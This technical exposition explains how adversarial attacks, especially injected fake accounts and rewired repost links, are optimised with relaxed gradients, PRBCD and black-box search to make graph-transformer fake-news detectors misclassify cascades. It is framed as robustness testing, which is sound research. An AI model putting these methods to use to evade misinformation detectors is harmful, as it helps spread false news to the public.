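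Distances need one more step, because a link with a low weight is unlikely to be in the final attacked graph and should hardly affect the shortest paths. Foth and colleagues therefore set each link's length to the reciprocal of its weight. A link of weight 1 has length 1, a link of weight 0.4 has length $1/0.4 = 2.5$, and a link of weight 0.01 has length 100. They compute shortest paths with these lengths and interpolate between the biases for the nearest whole numbers.

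B and D are four hops apart in the example. If the attack may rewire existing accounts and tries a link of weight 0.4 between them, the new road is shorter than the old path and the distance becomes 2.5. The bias is then halfway between those for two and three hops:

$$\tilde b = 0.5\,b_2 + 0.5\,b_3$$

A missing link has weight 0 and must have infinite length, so that no path uses it. The paper prints this length as minus infinity, a misprint for plus infinity. With a length of minus infinity, every shortest path would run through links that don't exist.

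When every edge weight is exactly zero or one, the method gives the original hop counts, in line with the first principle. The kinks occur where the shortest path changes. At a weight of 0.2, the candidate link between B and D has length 5, so the existing four-hop path is still the shortest, and the candidate doesn't affect the distance between them until its weight passes 0.25. When several shortest paths tie, the program picks one and differentiates the sum of its edge lengths.

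These flat stretches could limit the attack. Suppose Z's only link to the cascade has a weight below 1/8. Z's distance to every other account then exceeds the Gossipcop cap of eight hops, and if all longer distances share one bias, small changes in the weight don't affect that bias. A search that starts from low weights would need a gradient from another part of the model.

Running time is not much of a concern, because Graphormer already computes a shortest path and attention for every pair of nodes. The candidate links make the graph denser, which can slow down some shortest-path algorithms, but running time still grows at the same rate with the number of nodes.

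### GRIT

GRIT describes the relation between two nodes by where a random walk tends to go. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Inductive Biases in Transformers without Message Passing*, start from the matrix $M = D^{-1}A$, where $D$ holds the degrees. $M_{ij}$ is the probability that a walker at node $i$ steps to node $j$ if it picks one of $i$'s links at random. The encoding of a pair is the list

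$$P_{ij} = [\,I,\ M,\ M^2,\ \dots,\ M^{K-1}\,]_{ij}$$

which gives the probability of being at $j$ after 0, 1, 2 and up to $K-1$ steps from $i$.

In the example, a walker at D must step to C, and then steps to A or back to D with equal probability. The two-step entry from D to A is therefore 0.5. The entry from A to D is 1/6, because A has three links and C has two, so the walker steps to C with probability 1/3 and then to D with probability 1/2. The entry from a node to itself is the probability that the walker is back where it started, and GRIT adds these return probabilities to the node's input features.

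In each layer, GRIT then updates the pair encodings along with the node vectors and feeds in the degrees again. Ma and colleagues prove that a small network applied to $P_{ij}$ can approximate the hop count between any two nodes up to $K-1$ hops apart, so GRIT can in principle use anything Graphormer gets from distances. Random walks can also separate some graphs that hop counts cannot, such as the dodecahedron and the Desargues graph, which have 20 nodes each. More recently, *DiPhon* (2026) uses these encodings to generate graphs and describes them as more expressive and less computationally demanding than the spectral and cycle features in an earlier generator.

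These probabilities can also be computed when links have fractional weights. With a link of weight 0.4 between D and Z, D's degree is 1.4 and the walker at D goes to C with probability $1/1.4 \approx 0.71$. The two-step probability from D to A falls from 0.5 to about 0.36, and to 0.25 when the link has weight 1. Foth and colleagues therefore leave GRIT unchanged and only allow fractional entries in the adjacency matrix and the degrees.

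However, a new account's own encoding jumps when the account joins the graph. If Z's only link is to D and has weight 0.001, then Z's degree is also 0.001, so the probability of stepping from Z to D is 0.001/0.001 = 1. This probability is 1 for any positive weight, but there is no such step when the weight is 0. The same jump occurs in any model where attention weights over a node's neighbours must sum to one. It is harmless only if Z itself has almost no influence when its link is weak, which requires a separate adjustment described below.

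People normally compute the encodings once per graph and store them, but an attack must recompute them whenever it changes the graph. Leaving the random-walk encodings out of the gradient would save some of this work, and Foth and colleagues found that the attack remained strong without them. On the synthetic CLUSTER graphs, with a budget of 1% of the edges, GRIT's accuracy under attack was 44.1% with gradients through both encodings and degrees, 49.5% with gradients through degrees alone, and 69.1% under random search.

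### SAN and the Laplacian

Kreuzer, Beaini and colleagues introduced SAN, the Spectral Attention Network, in *Rethinking Graph Transformers with Spectral Attention* (2021). Its positional encodings come from the normalised Laplacian, a matrix computed from the links:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

An eigenvector of $L$ is a list of numbers $u$, one per node, that multiplying by $L$ only rescales, so that $Lu = \lambda u$. The factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue, which always lies between 0 and 2, as Garg (2024) notes in *Graph Transformers without Positional Encodings*. Eigenvectors with low eigenvalues vary slowly across the graph, so linked nodes tend to have similar numbers, much as neighbouring towns have similar latitudes, and each eigenvector works as a coordinate. SAN takes the lowest few eigenvalues with their eigenvectors and runs them through a separate small transformer to produce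 the encoding that goes with each node's features, as *Scaling Graph Transformers* (2025) describes.

These coordinates depend on the whole graph. Attaching Z to D changes only D's degree and none of the distances between existing nodes, but it usually shifts every node's coordinates at least slightly.

The Laplacian varies continuously with the link weights, but its eigenvectors are harder to differentiate. An eigenvector multiplied by -1 is still a valid eigenvector, so the sign the software returns is arbitrary. When two eigenvalues are close together, the derivatives of their eigenvectors become very large, and when the eigenvalues are equal, the derivatives don't exist.

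Foth and colleagues avoid differentiating the eigenvectors directly and use a first-order approximation from matrix perturbation theory. Let $U$ be the matrix of original eigenvectors and $\delta L$ the change in the Laplacian. Then

$$\delta\lambda_i \approx u_i^{\mathsf T}\,\delta L\,u_i, \qquad \delta u_i \approx \sum_{j:\,\lambda_j\neq\lambda_i} \frac{u_j^{\mathsf T}\,\delta L\,u_i}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}\;u_j$$

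Each eigenvalue shifts according to how $\delta L$ acts on its eigenvector. Each eigenvector gains a small component of every other eigenvector, which is larger when $\delta L$ couples the two strongly or when their eigenvalues are close. Since the original $U$ is fixed, the right-hand sides are simple functions of $\delta L$ that ordinary software can differentiate.

The approximation meets the first principle exactly only for the unaltered cascade. Once the attack has added a complete link, it gives slightly different coordinates from those SAN would compute for the new graph. The error is larger for new accounts, because even a weak link to one changes the Laplacian sharply. If Z attaches to D with weight 0.01, the matrix entry for the pair already has a magnitude of about 0.1, compared with 0.71 for a complete link. The error can send the search in a wrong direction.

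### Why repeated eigenvalues break the gradient

Foth and colleagues show the problem with the smallest possible matrix:

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad U=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{bmatrix}$$

$M$ has the eigenvalue 1 twice. Every vector is an eigenvector of this matrix, so any two perpendicular directions will do, and the columns of $U$ are one such choice. Adding a tiny number $\varepsilon$ to the lower right entry changes the eigenvalues to 1 and $1+\varepsilon$, and the only eigenvectors left (apart from their signs and lengths) are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The coordinates therefore turn by 45 degrees, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The formula above predicts no rotation because it skips pairs with equal eigenvalues.

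Repeated eigenvalues are common in repost trees. Foth and colleagues say they seldom occur in practice, which may be true of many other kinds of graph. The repost tree of a story with three direct sharers and no further reposts has eigenvalues 0, 1, 1 and 2. More generally, if two accounts reposted from the same source and nobody reposted from either of them, the vector with 1 for one account, −1 for the other and 0 for all other nodes is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. A star-shaped cascade has many such pairs.

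In a Gossipcop cascade of 58 nodes with about 44 attached to the root, at most 14 nodes can have others below them, so at least 44 are end points. The eigenvalue 1 therefore occurs at least 30 times, and at most 14 eigenvalues are lower. The Gossipcop version of SAN uses 24 eigenvectors, so at least ten of them belong to the eigenvalue 1, where the choice of basis is arbitrary. The ten eigenvectors used for Politifact may all have eigenvalues below 1, but lower eigenvalues can repeat too. For example, 0.29 occurs twice if three direct sharers each have exactly one reposter.

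Foth and colleagues offer two repairs. The one they use by default relies on the fact that some choice of original eigenvectors always changes continuously under a given perturbation. In the 2-by-2 example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ were legitimate eigenvectors of $M$ all along, and with them nothing jumps. To find the right choice for a repeated eigenvalue, they take its eigenvectors $\hat U$ and the perturbation $P$ and compute

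$$\hat U^{\mathsf T} P\, \hat U = Q\,\Lambda_P\,Q^{\mathsf T}, \qquad U_{\text{new}} = \hat U Q$$

That is, they find the eigenvectors $Q$ of the perturbation as seen within the repeated directions, and use them to rotate the original choice. For the example this works out as

$$\hat U^{\mathsf T} P\, \hat U=\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad Q=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat U Q=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

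The rotated eigenvectors are the ones the perturbed matrix requires. The extra computation is small even for cascades, because it covers only the repeated block, about 30 by 30 on Gossipcop. The guarantee holds only along the straight line from the original graph to one particular perturbed graph. A different perturbation may need a different rotation, so the encodings can still jump as the search moves from one candidate set of links to another.

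The other repair shifts equal eigenvalues apart, then lets the software differentiate through the eigenvectors as usual. Lin, Blaser and Wang had done this in 2022 by adding random noise to the adjacency matrix, which usually separates equal eigenvalues but isn't guaranteed to. Foth and colleagues instead calculate the smallest set of shifts that leaves every pair of eigenvalues at least 0.0001 apart, and add these shifts without changing the eigenvectors. For example, the eigenvalues 0, 1, 1 and 2 become 0, 0.99995, 1.00005 and 2. The gradient then exists, but dividing by a gap of 0.0001 can multiply a term by 10,000. The two repairs gave attacks of about equal strength.

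Even without an attack, SAN's encoding of a cascade depends on which of the equivalent eigenvectors the software returns, so different numerical libraries could produce different inputs for the same story. Neither repair fixes this, but newer designs do. SignNet and BasisNet turn eigenvectors into encodings that don't depend on that choice, and *Graph Convolutional Attention* (2026) reports that people now routinely plug them into graph transformers. Garg's Eigenformer builds its attention from the Laplacian in a way that provably gives the same weights for any choice of eigenvector signs or directions.

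### SAN's two kinds of attention

SAN also uses the links inside its attention layers. Each node has one set of attention weights for its neighbours and another for all remaining nodes, each computed with its own learned queries and keys. A setting $\gamma$ gives neighbours $1/(1+\gamma)$ of the total attention and the remaining nodes $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$.

In the relaxation, a fractional link takes part in both. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that a pair belongs to one kind of attention, Foth and colleagues add its logarithm to the raw score before the softmax:

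$$\tilde\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{w_{ij}+\log p_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{w_{ik}+\log p_{ik}}} = \frac{p_{ij}\,e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k p_{ik}\,e^{w_{ik}}}$$

A link of weight 0.4 has $p = 0.4$ in the attention over neighbours and $p = 0.6$ in the attention over non-neighbours. A link of weight 1 counts fully in the attention over neighbours and drops out of the attention over non-neighbours, as in the original model. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, which is correct here but causes problems for gradients, so the program keeps $p$ at or above one billionth.

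SAN is much less global on these datasets than its design suggests. Tuning sets $\gamma$ to 0.0043 for Gossipcop and 0.0143 for Politifact, so in each attention operation a node's non-neighbours together receive about 0.4% and 1.4% of the weight, respectively. Apart from its positional encodings, SAN is therefore close to a message-passing network with attention.

### GPS

Rampášek, Galkin and colleagues (2022), in *Recipe for a General, Powerful, Scalable Graph Transformer*, describe GPS as a framework in which the user picks a positional encoding, a message-passing layer and a form of global attention. Each GPS layer runs message passing and attention side by side, adds the results and passes the sum through a small network:

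$$X^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{MPNN}(X^{(l)}, A) + \mathrm{GlobalAttn}(X^{(l)})\big)$$

The attention term contains no $A$, so links affect the output only through message passing and the positional encodings. Accuracy seems to depend heavily on message passing. On MalNet-Tiny, a collection of graphs of function calls in software, accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 73.9% when Rampášek and colleagues removed the message-passing layers. Removing global attention instead lowered accuracy by about one point. They suggest that message passing may be needed because there is too little graph data, since Graphormer did very well without it on a dataset of millions of molecules.

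Foth and colleagues use Laplacian eigenvectors with GPS and relax them as they do for SAN. They use GatedGCN for message passing. It computes a gate for each link, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the neighbour's vector passes through. The relaxation multiplies the gate by the link's weight. If D's links to C and Z have equal gates before this step, and their weights are 1 and 0.4, Z contributes $0.4/1.4 \approx 29\%$ of the incoming message and C the other 71%.

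GPS accepts many encodings, which Rampášek and colleagues group into six categories. Foth and colleagues point out that most of the examples use distances, degrees, eigenvectors or random walks, all of which their relaxations cover. Other examples, such as counts of triangles and rings or a label for each connected part of the graph, would need new work. This matters little for fake news detection, because a repost tree has no rings and only one connected part.

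### Polynormer

Polynormer (Deng, Yue and Zhang, 2024) has no positional encodings. It is designed to compute high-degree polynomials of the node features, using computation that grows linearly with the size of the graph. Its local layers apply GAT's attention over direct neighbours and multiply the result element by element with other features. Its global layers then let all nodes exchange information without using the links.

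Only the neighbour list in the local layers is therefore discrete. Foth and colleagues relax it with SAN's formula, adding the logarithm of the link's weight to the attention score. Their program computes this local attention for every pair of nodes, which makes Polynormer slower. The extra work would exceed the computation for global attention only in graphs with more nodes than the square of the model's width. That threshold is 2,304 nodes for the Gossipcop version and 1,024 for the Politifact version, far more than an average cascade has.

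Polynormer takes in the graph's links only through neighbour attention, which can be a handicap. Foth and colleagues could not train it to match the other models on Reddit Threads, whose nodes have no features. They suspect that neighbour attention alone gives the model too little information about the shape of the graph.

### When an account is only partly present

Relaxing the links is not enough for node injection. Suppose Z has a link of weight 0.001. Global attention in GPS and Polynormer ignores links, so every other node would attend to Z as if it were a full member of the cascade. When the weight reached 0 and Z dropped out, the output would jump, which breaks the second principle.

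Foth and colleagues therefore also give each node a probability $p_j$ of belonging to the cascade, calculated from the weights of its links, and add $\log p_j$ to every attention score directed at that node. The result has the same form as SAN's relaxed attention:

$$\tilde\alpha_{ij} = \frac{p_j\,e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k p_k\,e^{w_{ik}}}$$

Suppose a node attends to only two others, Z, which has probability 0.25, and D, which has probability 1, and their raw scores are equal. Z's share of the attention is $0.25/(0.25+1) = 0.2$ and D's is 0.8. If Z's probability were 1, each would get half. As Z's probability approaches 0, its share does too, so the jumps in Z's encoding that occur in GRIT stop affecting the other nodes. Models that pool by a sum or mean also weight each node by $p_j$ when pooling.

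### Which relaxations helped the attack

To see where the useful gradients come from, Foth and colleagues repeated their attacks with some relaxations switched off. On CLUSTER, at a 1% budget, the attack reduced Graphormer's accuracy to 46.8% with only the degree relaxation, 50.8% with only the distance relaxation and 52.6% with both. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so combining the two was worse than using either alone. When they barred changes to the links of the labelled nodes, the distance relaxation gave the stronger attack, with accuracy at 60.7% compared with 68.5% for the degree relaxation. A tester can't know in advance which relaxation will work best, and they recommend trying them separately.

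The pattern is much clearer for node injection. The next table shows accuracy under attack at a budget of 10% of the edges. Each figure is an average over four runs on 50 test cascades, so one cascade changes a run's accuracy by two percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Node probabilities only | All relaxations | All except node probabilities | Random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graphormer, Politifact | 66.5% | 67.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
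| Graphormer, Gossipcop | 38.5% | 38.0% | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| GRIT, Politifact | 34.5% | 34.5% | 54.5% | 76.0% |
| GRIT, Gossipcop | 73.5% | 75.0% | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| SAN, Politifact | 77.0% | 83.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| SAN, Gossipcop | 89.5% | 91.5% | 90.1% | 87.5% |

For Graphormer and GRIT, the node probabilities alone produce an attack as strong as the full set, and leaving them out weakens the attack by 8 to 20 points. SAN on Gossipcop is the exception, since none of its variants in the table beat random search. Its gradients therefore appear to be of little use there. The arbitrary eigenvectors could be one cause, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the attack with no gradient through them did no better than random search either.

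A new account with a single link has a node probability equal to that link's weight, wherever the link leads. When node probabilities are the only relaxation used, the gradient can therefore help choose which account to add but not where to attach it. Foth and colleagues designed the test to study structure, but a search with almost no guidance about position did as much damage to Graphormer and GRIT as one with that guidance. This suggests that the choice of account matters much more than its place in the tree.

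## Searching for the most damaging change with gradients

The gradients of a relaxed detector indicate which links would raise the attack score. The tester must then use them to construct an ordinary cascade with a whole number of added accounts, within the budget. The usual method gives every possible change a probability, adjusts the probabilities in steps along the gradient, and then uses them to sample the changes to make. Foth and colleagues adapt a version of this method, PRBCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent), to added accounts.

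### The objective and the loss

Let $B$ be a matrix with a 1 for every pair of nodes whose link the attacker flips and a 0 for every other pair. A flip adds a missing link or removes an existing one, so the altered adjacency matrix is

$$\tilde A = A + (\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T} - 2A)\odot B$$

where $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}$ is a matrix of ones and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The bracket equals +1 for a missing link and −1 for an existing one. With each pair counted once, the search becomes

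$$\max_{B\in\{0,1\}^{n\times n},\ \sum B\,\le\,\Delta}\ \mathcal L_{\mathrm{atk}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde A, X)\big)$$

For graph classification, Foth and colleagues use the loss

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{atk}} = -\,l_y + \sum_{c\neq y} l_c$$

Here $l_c$ is the detector's raw score for class $c$, before the softmax turns scores into probabilities, and $y$ is the correct class. With only two classes, the loss is the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. If a fake story scores 2.1 for "fake" and 0.4 for "real", the loss is −1.7, and the verdict flips once the loss rises above zero. For a true story, raising the loss pushes the verdict towards "fake". The reported accuracies combine both kinds of error.

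Raw scores are useful because probabilities barely change when a detector is confident. If the correct class leads by 10 points, its probability is 0.99995, and its slope with respect to that lead is about 0.00005, compared with 0.25 at a tie. PyTorch Geometric includes a standard implementation of PRBCD that uses the difference between probabilities by default. It also offers a margin loss on the raw scores, which equals the loss above when there are two classes.

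The choice of loss matters more when one budget covers thousands of nodes in a single graph. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, found that attacks using the common cross-entropy loss use much of a small budget on nodes the model already gets wrong. When the loss counted only correctly classified nodes, a simple greedy attack on the PubMed citation graph lowered accuracy twice as much. Attacks on news cascades avoid this problem because each cascade has its own budget.

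### Adjusting probabilities

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, let each entry of $B$ take any value between 0 and 1. During the search, an entry is the fraction of a flip applied in the relaxed model, and after the search, it is the probability of making the full flip.

Every step first adds the gradient, multiplied by a learning rate, to the current values. The new values may fall outside the range from 0 to 1 or add up to more than the budget, so a projection replaces them with the closest values that satisfy both limits. If clipping them to the range is enough, the projection stops there. Otherwise it subtracts the same number $\mu$ from every value $a_i$ before clipping:

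$$p_i = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ a_i-\mu)\big), \qquad \text{with } \mu \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i p_i = \Delta$$

The program finds $\mu$ by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

Suppose the budget is one link and a gradient step leaves four candidate links with weights of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1. Clipping gives a total of 1.7, which is over the budget. Subtracting 0.25 from each and clipping again gives 0.65, 0.35, 0 and 0, which add up to 1. A link with a positive gradient can therefore still lose weight if others have larger gradients.

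The budget now holds only on average. If the program draws each link independently with these probabilities, it picks exactly one link 54.5% of the time, neither link 22.75% of the time, and both links, which exceeds the budget, 22.75% of the time. Xu and colleagues therefore draw several times and keep the most damaging result that fits the budget. Geisler and colleagues replace the first draw with the $\Delta$ links that have the highest probabilities, so at least one result always fits.

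Changing a link by a small fraction can look damaging even when flipping it completely would do little damage. In *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out that many attacks measure the slope at a link's current value and assume it stays constant over the whole flip. They instead average the slopes at several weights between 0 and 1, but only for a shortlist of links, because doing this for every pair would take too much computation. Their criticism concerns attacks that flip one link at a time. It applies less to projected gradient descent, which recomputes the slopes as the weights grow. A comment in PRBCD example code distributed by Debian recommends a learning rate high enough to use up the budget within a few steps, partly because this reduces the gap between fractional and whole links.

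### One random block at a time

The method of Xu and colleagues stores a value and a gradient for every pair of nodes. According to Geisler and colleagues, this takes around 20 GB of memory for PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes. For a graph of 2.4 million products, the dense adjacency matrix alone would take 24 terabytes.

PRBCD avoids this by working on a small random block of candidate links. In PyTorch Geometric's version, it runs as follows:

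1. Draw a block of candidate links at random and give each a weight of 0.0000001.
2. Run the relaxed model, compute gradients for the links in the block, then update and project their weights.
3. Build an ordinary graph with the $\Delta$ heaviest links and compute the detector's prediction. If this is the most damaging graph so far, save the block and its weights.
4. Keep the links that still have a noticeable weight, up to half the block, and replace the rest with new random ones.
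5. After 100 steps, go back to the best block and adjust its weights for another 25 steps without replacing any links.
6. Go back to the last saved block and weights, draw up to 20 ordinary graphs from them and return the most damaging.

*Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) calls the fourth step "survival-of-the-fittest". This step works because the final answer can include only a few links, so the program doesn't need to store the millions it rejected.

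The block can still miss good links. On small graphs, Geisler and colleagues found that a wide range of block sizes did about as well as the full search, and sometimes better. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, though running more steps could make up for a small block. *EvA* (2025), which proposes evolutionary search as an alternative to gradients, notes that computing gradients on random blocks is a further relaxation, in addition to the fractional links. Neither approximation comes with a guarantee, so the accuracy PRBCD finds is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible attack.

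Other methods also keep the search small. Geisler and colleagues offer a greedy version that flips the links with the largest gradients in each block and rarely reverses a flip. According to a comment in the example code, it is faster for small budgets but less consistent, and most attack budgets in fake news detection are small. In *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) keep a probability for every pair of nodes but run the model on a sparse graph sampled from those probabilities at each step. Their attack, which poisons training data, took less than a sixth of the time of earlier methods and used about an eleventh of the GPU memory.

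### Injection as link-adding

PRBCD changes links between nodes that are already in the graph, which is why Foth and colleagues add the outside accounts as isolated nodes before the search. In matrix form, the enlarged graph and its possible flips are:

$$\hat A=\begin{bmatrix}A&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad \hat B=\begin{bmatrix}B&E\\E^{\mathsf T}&F\end{bmatrix}$$

The first rows and columns belong to the cascade and the rest to the outside accounts. $B$ contains changes within the cascade, $E$ contains links between the cascade and outside accounts, and $F$ contains links among outside accounts. Adding account Z below D in the five-account example means setting one entry of $E$ to 1.

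If the program did not prune the unconnected accounts after the flips, global attention would include about 300,000 of them on Gossipcop, and the model's prediction for the "unaltered" cascade would change.

The attack can change only links in the parts of $\hat B$ it samples from. Leaving out $B$ therefore protects the original links, and leaving out $F$ mostly makes the search more efficient. For an average Gossipcop cascade, $E$ has about 17.9 million possible links and $F$ about 48 billion, so a block of 1,000 links drawn from both would contain, on average, less than one link to the cascade.

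A block drawn from $E$ will seldom contain the same outside node twice. A random set of 1,000 links should contain about two pairs that share an outside node on Gossipcop and 12 on Politifact, so most selected links will add a separate account.

### The probability that an account belongs

The relaxed model weights each account by its probability of belonging to the cascade, which Foth and colleagues estimate from the links. Account $i$ is outside the cascade only if every possible connection fails, either because the link is absent or because the neighbour is itself outside. If the link to neighbour $j$ has probability $\tilde A'_{ij}$ and $j$ belongs with probability $p_j$, that connection fails with probability $1-\tilde A'_{ij}p_j$. Treating the connections as independent, one can multiply these failure probabilities and subtract the product from 1:

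$$p_i^{(t+1)} = 1-\prod_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}\big(1-\tilde A'_{ij}\,p_j^{(t)}\big),\qquad p_i^{(0)}=1$$

Since each node's probability depends on its neighbours' probabilities, the program starts every node at 1 and repeats the calculation. Starting them at 0 would leave every node at 0, including the story.

Suppose account u links to a real member of the cascade with probability 0.3, and account w links only to u, with probability 0.5. The real member has a probability of 1 throughout. The exact answers are 0.30 for u and $0.3\times0.5=0.15$ for w, but the iteration gives:

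| Round | u | w |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Limit | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Exact | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The limit is too high because u and w each count the other as support. Account w can reach the cascade only through u, so its link gives u no additional way in. The formula nevertheless treats w as an independent connection:

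$$p_u = 1-0.7\,(1-0.5\,p_w),\qquad p_w=0.5\,p_u$$

The solution is $p_u = 0.3/0.825\approx0.36$. Ignoring any support that passes back through the account itself would give the exact values here.

Foth and colleagues recommend setting the number of rounds to about the length of the longest chain of added accounts, and expect two to five rounds to be enough for most attacks. In this example, two rounds give w more than twice its true probability. The formula also fails when two outside accounts have a complete link to each other and no link to the cascade. Both keep a probability of 1 however many rounds are run, so pruning has to remove such pairs.

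None of this affects the news results, because the search excludes links between outside accounts. Every original node has at least one complete link to another original node, so its probability stays at 1. Outside accounts therefore link only to nodes with probability 1, and the formula gives their exact probabilities after one round. For example, if Z has links of weight 0.3 to B and 0.5 to D, its probability is $1-0.7\times0.5=0.65$. The double counting would matter in a test that allowed outside accounts to repost from one another.

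The relaxed model uses these probabilities in pooling as well as in attention. In mean pooling, it replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

$$g=\frac{\sum_v p_v h_v}{\sum_v p_v}$$

If Z joins the six nodes of the example with probability 0.25, it makes up $0.25/6.25=4\%$ of the summary, compared with 14% as a full member. Sum pooling uses only the numerator of this fraction. GPS and Polynormer use sum pooling on both news datasets, GRIT uses it on Gossipcop, and SAN uses it on Politifact. The derivative of the sum with respect to $p_Z$ includes Z's vector $h_Z$, so the gradient directly reflects what the account would add. Graphormer makes its prediction from an artificial node, so the probabilities affect its prediction only through attention.

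### Settings and cost on UPFD

Foth and colleagues attack the first 50 test cascades of each dataset and repeat the attack with four random seeds. They use three main settings:

| Setting | Value | Cost for each cascade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps | 125 | A forward and a backward pass through the relaxed model at each step, plus one ordinary prediction in the standard code |
| Final samples | 20 | Up to 20 ordinary predictions |
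| Block size | 1,000 links | Up to 1,000 extra nodes in every relaxed pass |

With the standard code, this comes to as many as 270 forward passes per cascade and budget, or 54,000 for 50 cascades and four seeds. The 125 relaxed passes require the most computation. Nearly every link in the block brings in a different account, so an average Gossipcop cascade grows from 58 nodes to about 1,058 during the search. The number of attention weights rises from about 3,400 to 1.1 million per attention operation. The model must also recompute its positional encodings at every step.

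Larger blocks are common for message-passing networks. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) used a block of one million links on a citation graph with 169,000 nodes. On Gossipcop, a million random links would add almost all the outside accounts, and one attention operation would then need close to 90 billion weights, or about 350 GB at four bytes each.

The small block limits how much of the search space PRBCD can cover. If Foth and colleagues kept the standard schedule, PRBCD replaced at least half the block 99 times and tried between 50,500 and 100,000 links per cascade. That is at most 0.6% of the possible links on Gossipcop and 1.9% on Politifact. By the same estimate, it tried a much larger share of the outside nodes, 15–28% on Gossipcop and 71–91% on Politifact. Each node has dozens of possible links, and PRBCD needs to draw only one of them to try the node. If the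 attack's effect depends mainly on which accounts join the cascade and not on where they attach, the Politifact search was fairly thorough. The Gossipcop search left out most of the pool, although many accounts appear there several times.

### Which gradients matter

These details help explain the earlier results with some relaxations switched off. On Gossipcop at a 10% budget, Graphormer's accuracy was about 38% with node probabilities, 53.5% with only the degree and distance gradients, and 61.5% under random search. Graphormer classifies 49 of the 50 unaltered cascades correctly, and these attacks reduce that number to about 19, 27 and 31, respectively.

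The comparison between 38% and 53.5% is the more informative one because both searches use the same number of steps and the same block size. Random search evaluates the model as many times as the gradient attack, but it uses far less computing time because it never processes the enlarged graph. It would also try only about 1,350 accounts (270 attempts with five accounts each), compared with an estimated 45,000 or more for PRBCD. PRBCD's advantage over random search may therefore come partly from trying more accounts. Even so, random search produces about 60% of the total drop in accuracy, so many of these verdicts are easy to change.

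Node probabilities probably help so much because most candidates start at a weight of almost zero and get only one gradient step before the program decides whether to replace them. At that weight, Graphormer's distance relaxation puts a new account about ten million hops away, far beyond the cap of eight, so the relaxation's gradient is zero. The degree relaxation does have a gradient, but it measures the effect of changing a node's degree vector, whereas the node probability directly measures the effect of the account joining the cascade.

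The other feature is the size of the enlarged graph. Without node probabilities, Graphormer's artificial node would give nearly full attention to accounts with almost no link to the cascade, which make up about 1,000 of the 1,058 nodes. The gradient would then reflect the influence of many accounts that are absent from the final cascade, which has only about five added accounts.

For some other models, the search barely reduced accuracy without node probabilities. GRIT's accuracy on Gossipcop cascades fell from 84% to 83%, and SAN's accuracy on Politifact stayed at 86%.

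Gradients through degrees and distances are more useful when the attack rewires existing nodes, which doesn't involve node probabilities. On CLUSTER, random search with a budget of 1% lowered Graphormer's accuracy only from 77.9% to 66.5%, while every search that used these gradients lowered it to below 53%. The links largely determine the right answer in CLUSTER, whereas each account added to the news data also brings 768 features.

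For node injection, a tester can begin with node probabilities alone and skip the computationally heavy gradients through eigenvectors or random walks. Position may still matter even though the structural gradients have a weak effect, because PRBCD tests complete cascades on the detector at every step and can select a good position by chance. Keeping the chosen accounts and reattaching them at random points would show how much their positions contribute.

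## Testing without access to the model's gradients

PRBCD is a gradient attack that works on a relaxed copy of the detector, so its effectiveness depends on the quality of that copy's gradients. For SAN on Gossipcop, random search did slightly more damage than PRBCD. Black-box tests avoid this weakness because they don't use the detector's gradients. They are also closer to what an outsider could do.

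Researchers have tested detectors without gradients in several ways. Wan and colleagues send altered cascades to the detector and learn from its outputs. Zhu and colleagues use surrogate models to plan their attack. Wang and colleagues simulate groups of controlled accounts and use reinforcement learning to decide what each account shares. *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information* (Zeng, Peng and Li, 2025) extends this approach. *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) needs only one query, but that query has to return the vector of every node.

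| Study | Graph | What the attacker sees | Budget | News detectors attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wan and colleagues | Twitter cascades | Probability of each class | Up to 5% more accounts | GCN |
| Zhu and colleagues | Cascades, and two graphs that join many stories | The news data and surrogate models | One new share per original sharer | GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE, BiGCN and DECOR-GCN |
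| Wang and colleagues | One graph of users and posts | The whole graph, its labels and the architecture | 170 accounts on Politifact, 1,600 on Gossipcop | GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE |
| Zeng and colleagues | One graph of users and posts | The detector's verdicts | Same numbers of accounts as Wang and colleagues | GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE, BiGCN, GCAN |
| Kohli and Sikdar | Citation networks, molecules and others | Node vectors from one query | A cap on the weight of the new links | None |

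### Learning from the detector's answers

GRABNEL, the attack by Wan and colleagues, uses Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding good inputs when each trial is expensive. For each cascade, it works as follows:

1. Make a few random changes, one at a time, and record the attack loss the detector gives for each.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts the loss from the altered graph.
3. Look for changes where the regression predicts a high loss or is very unsure, and try the best of them on the detector.
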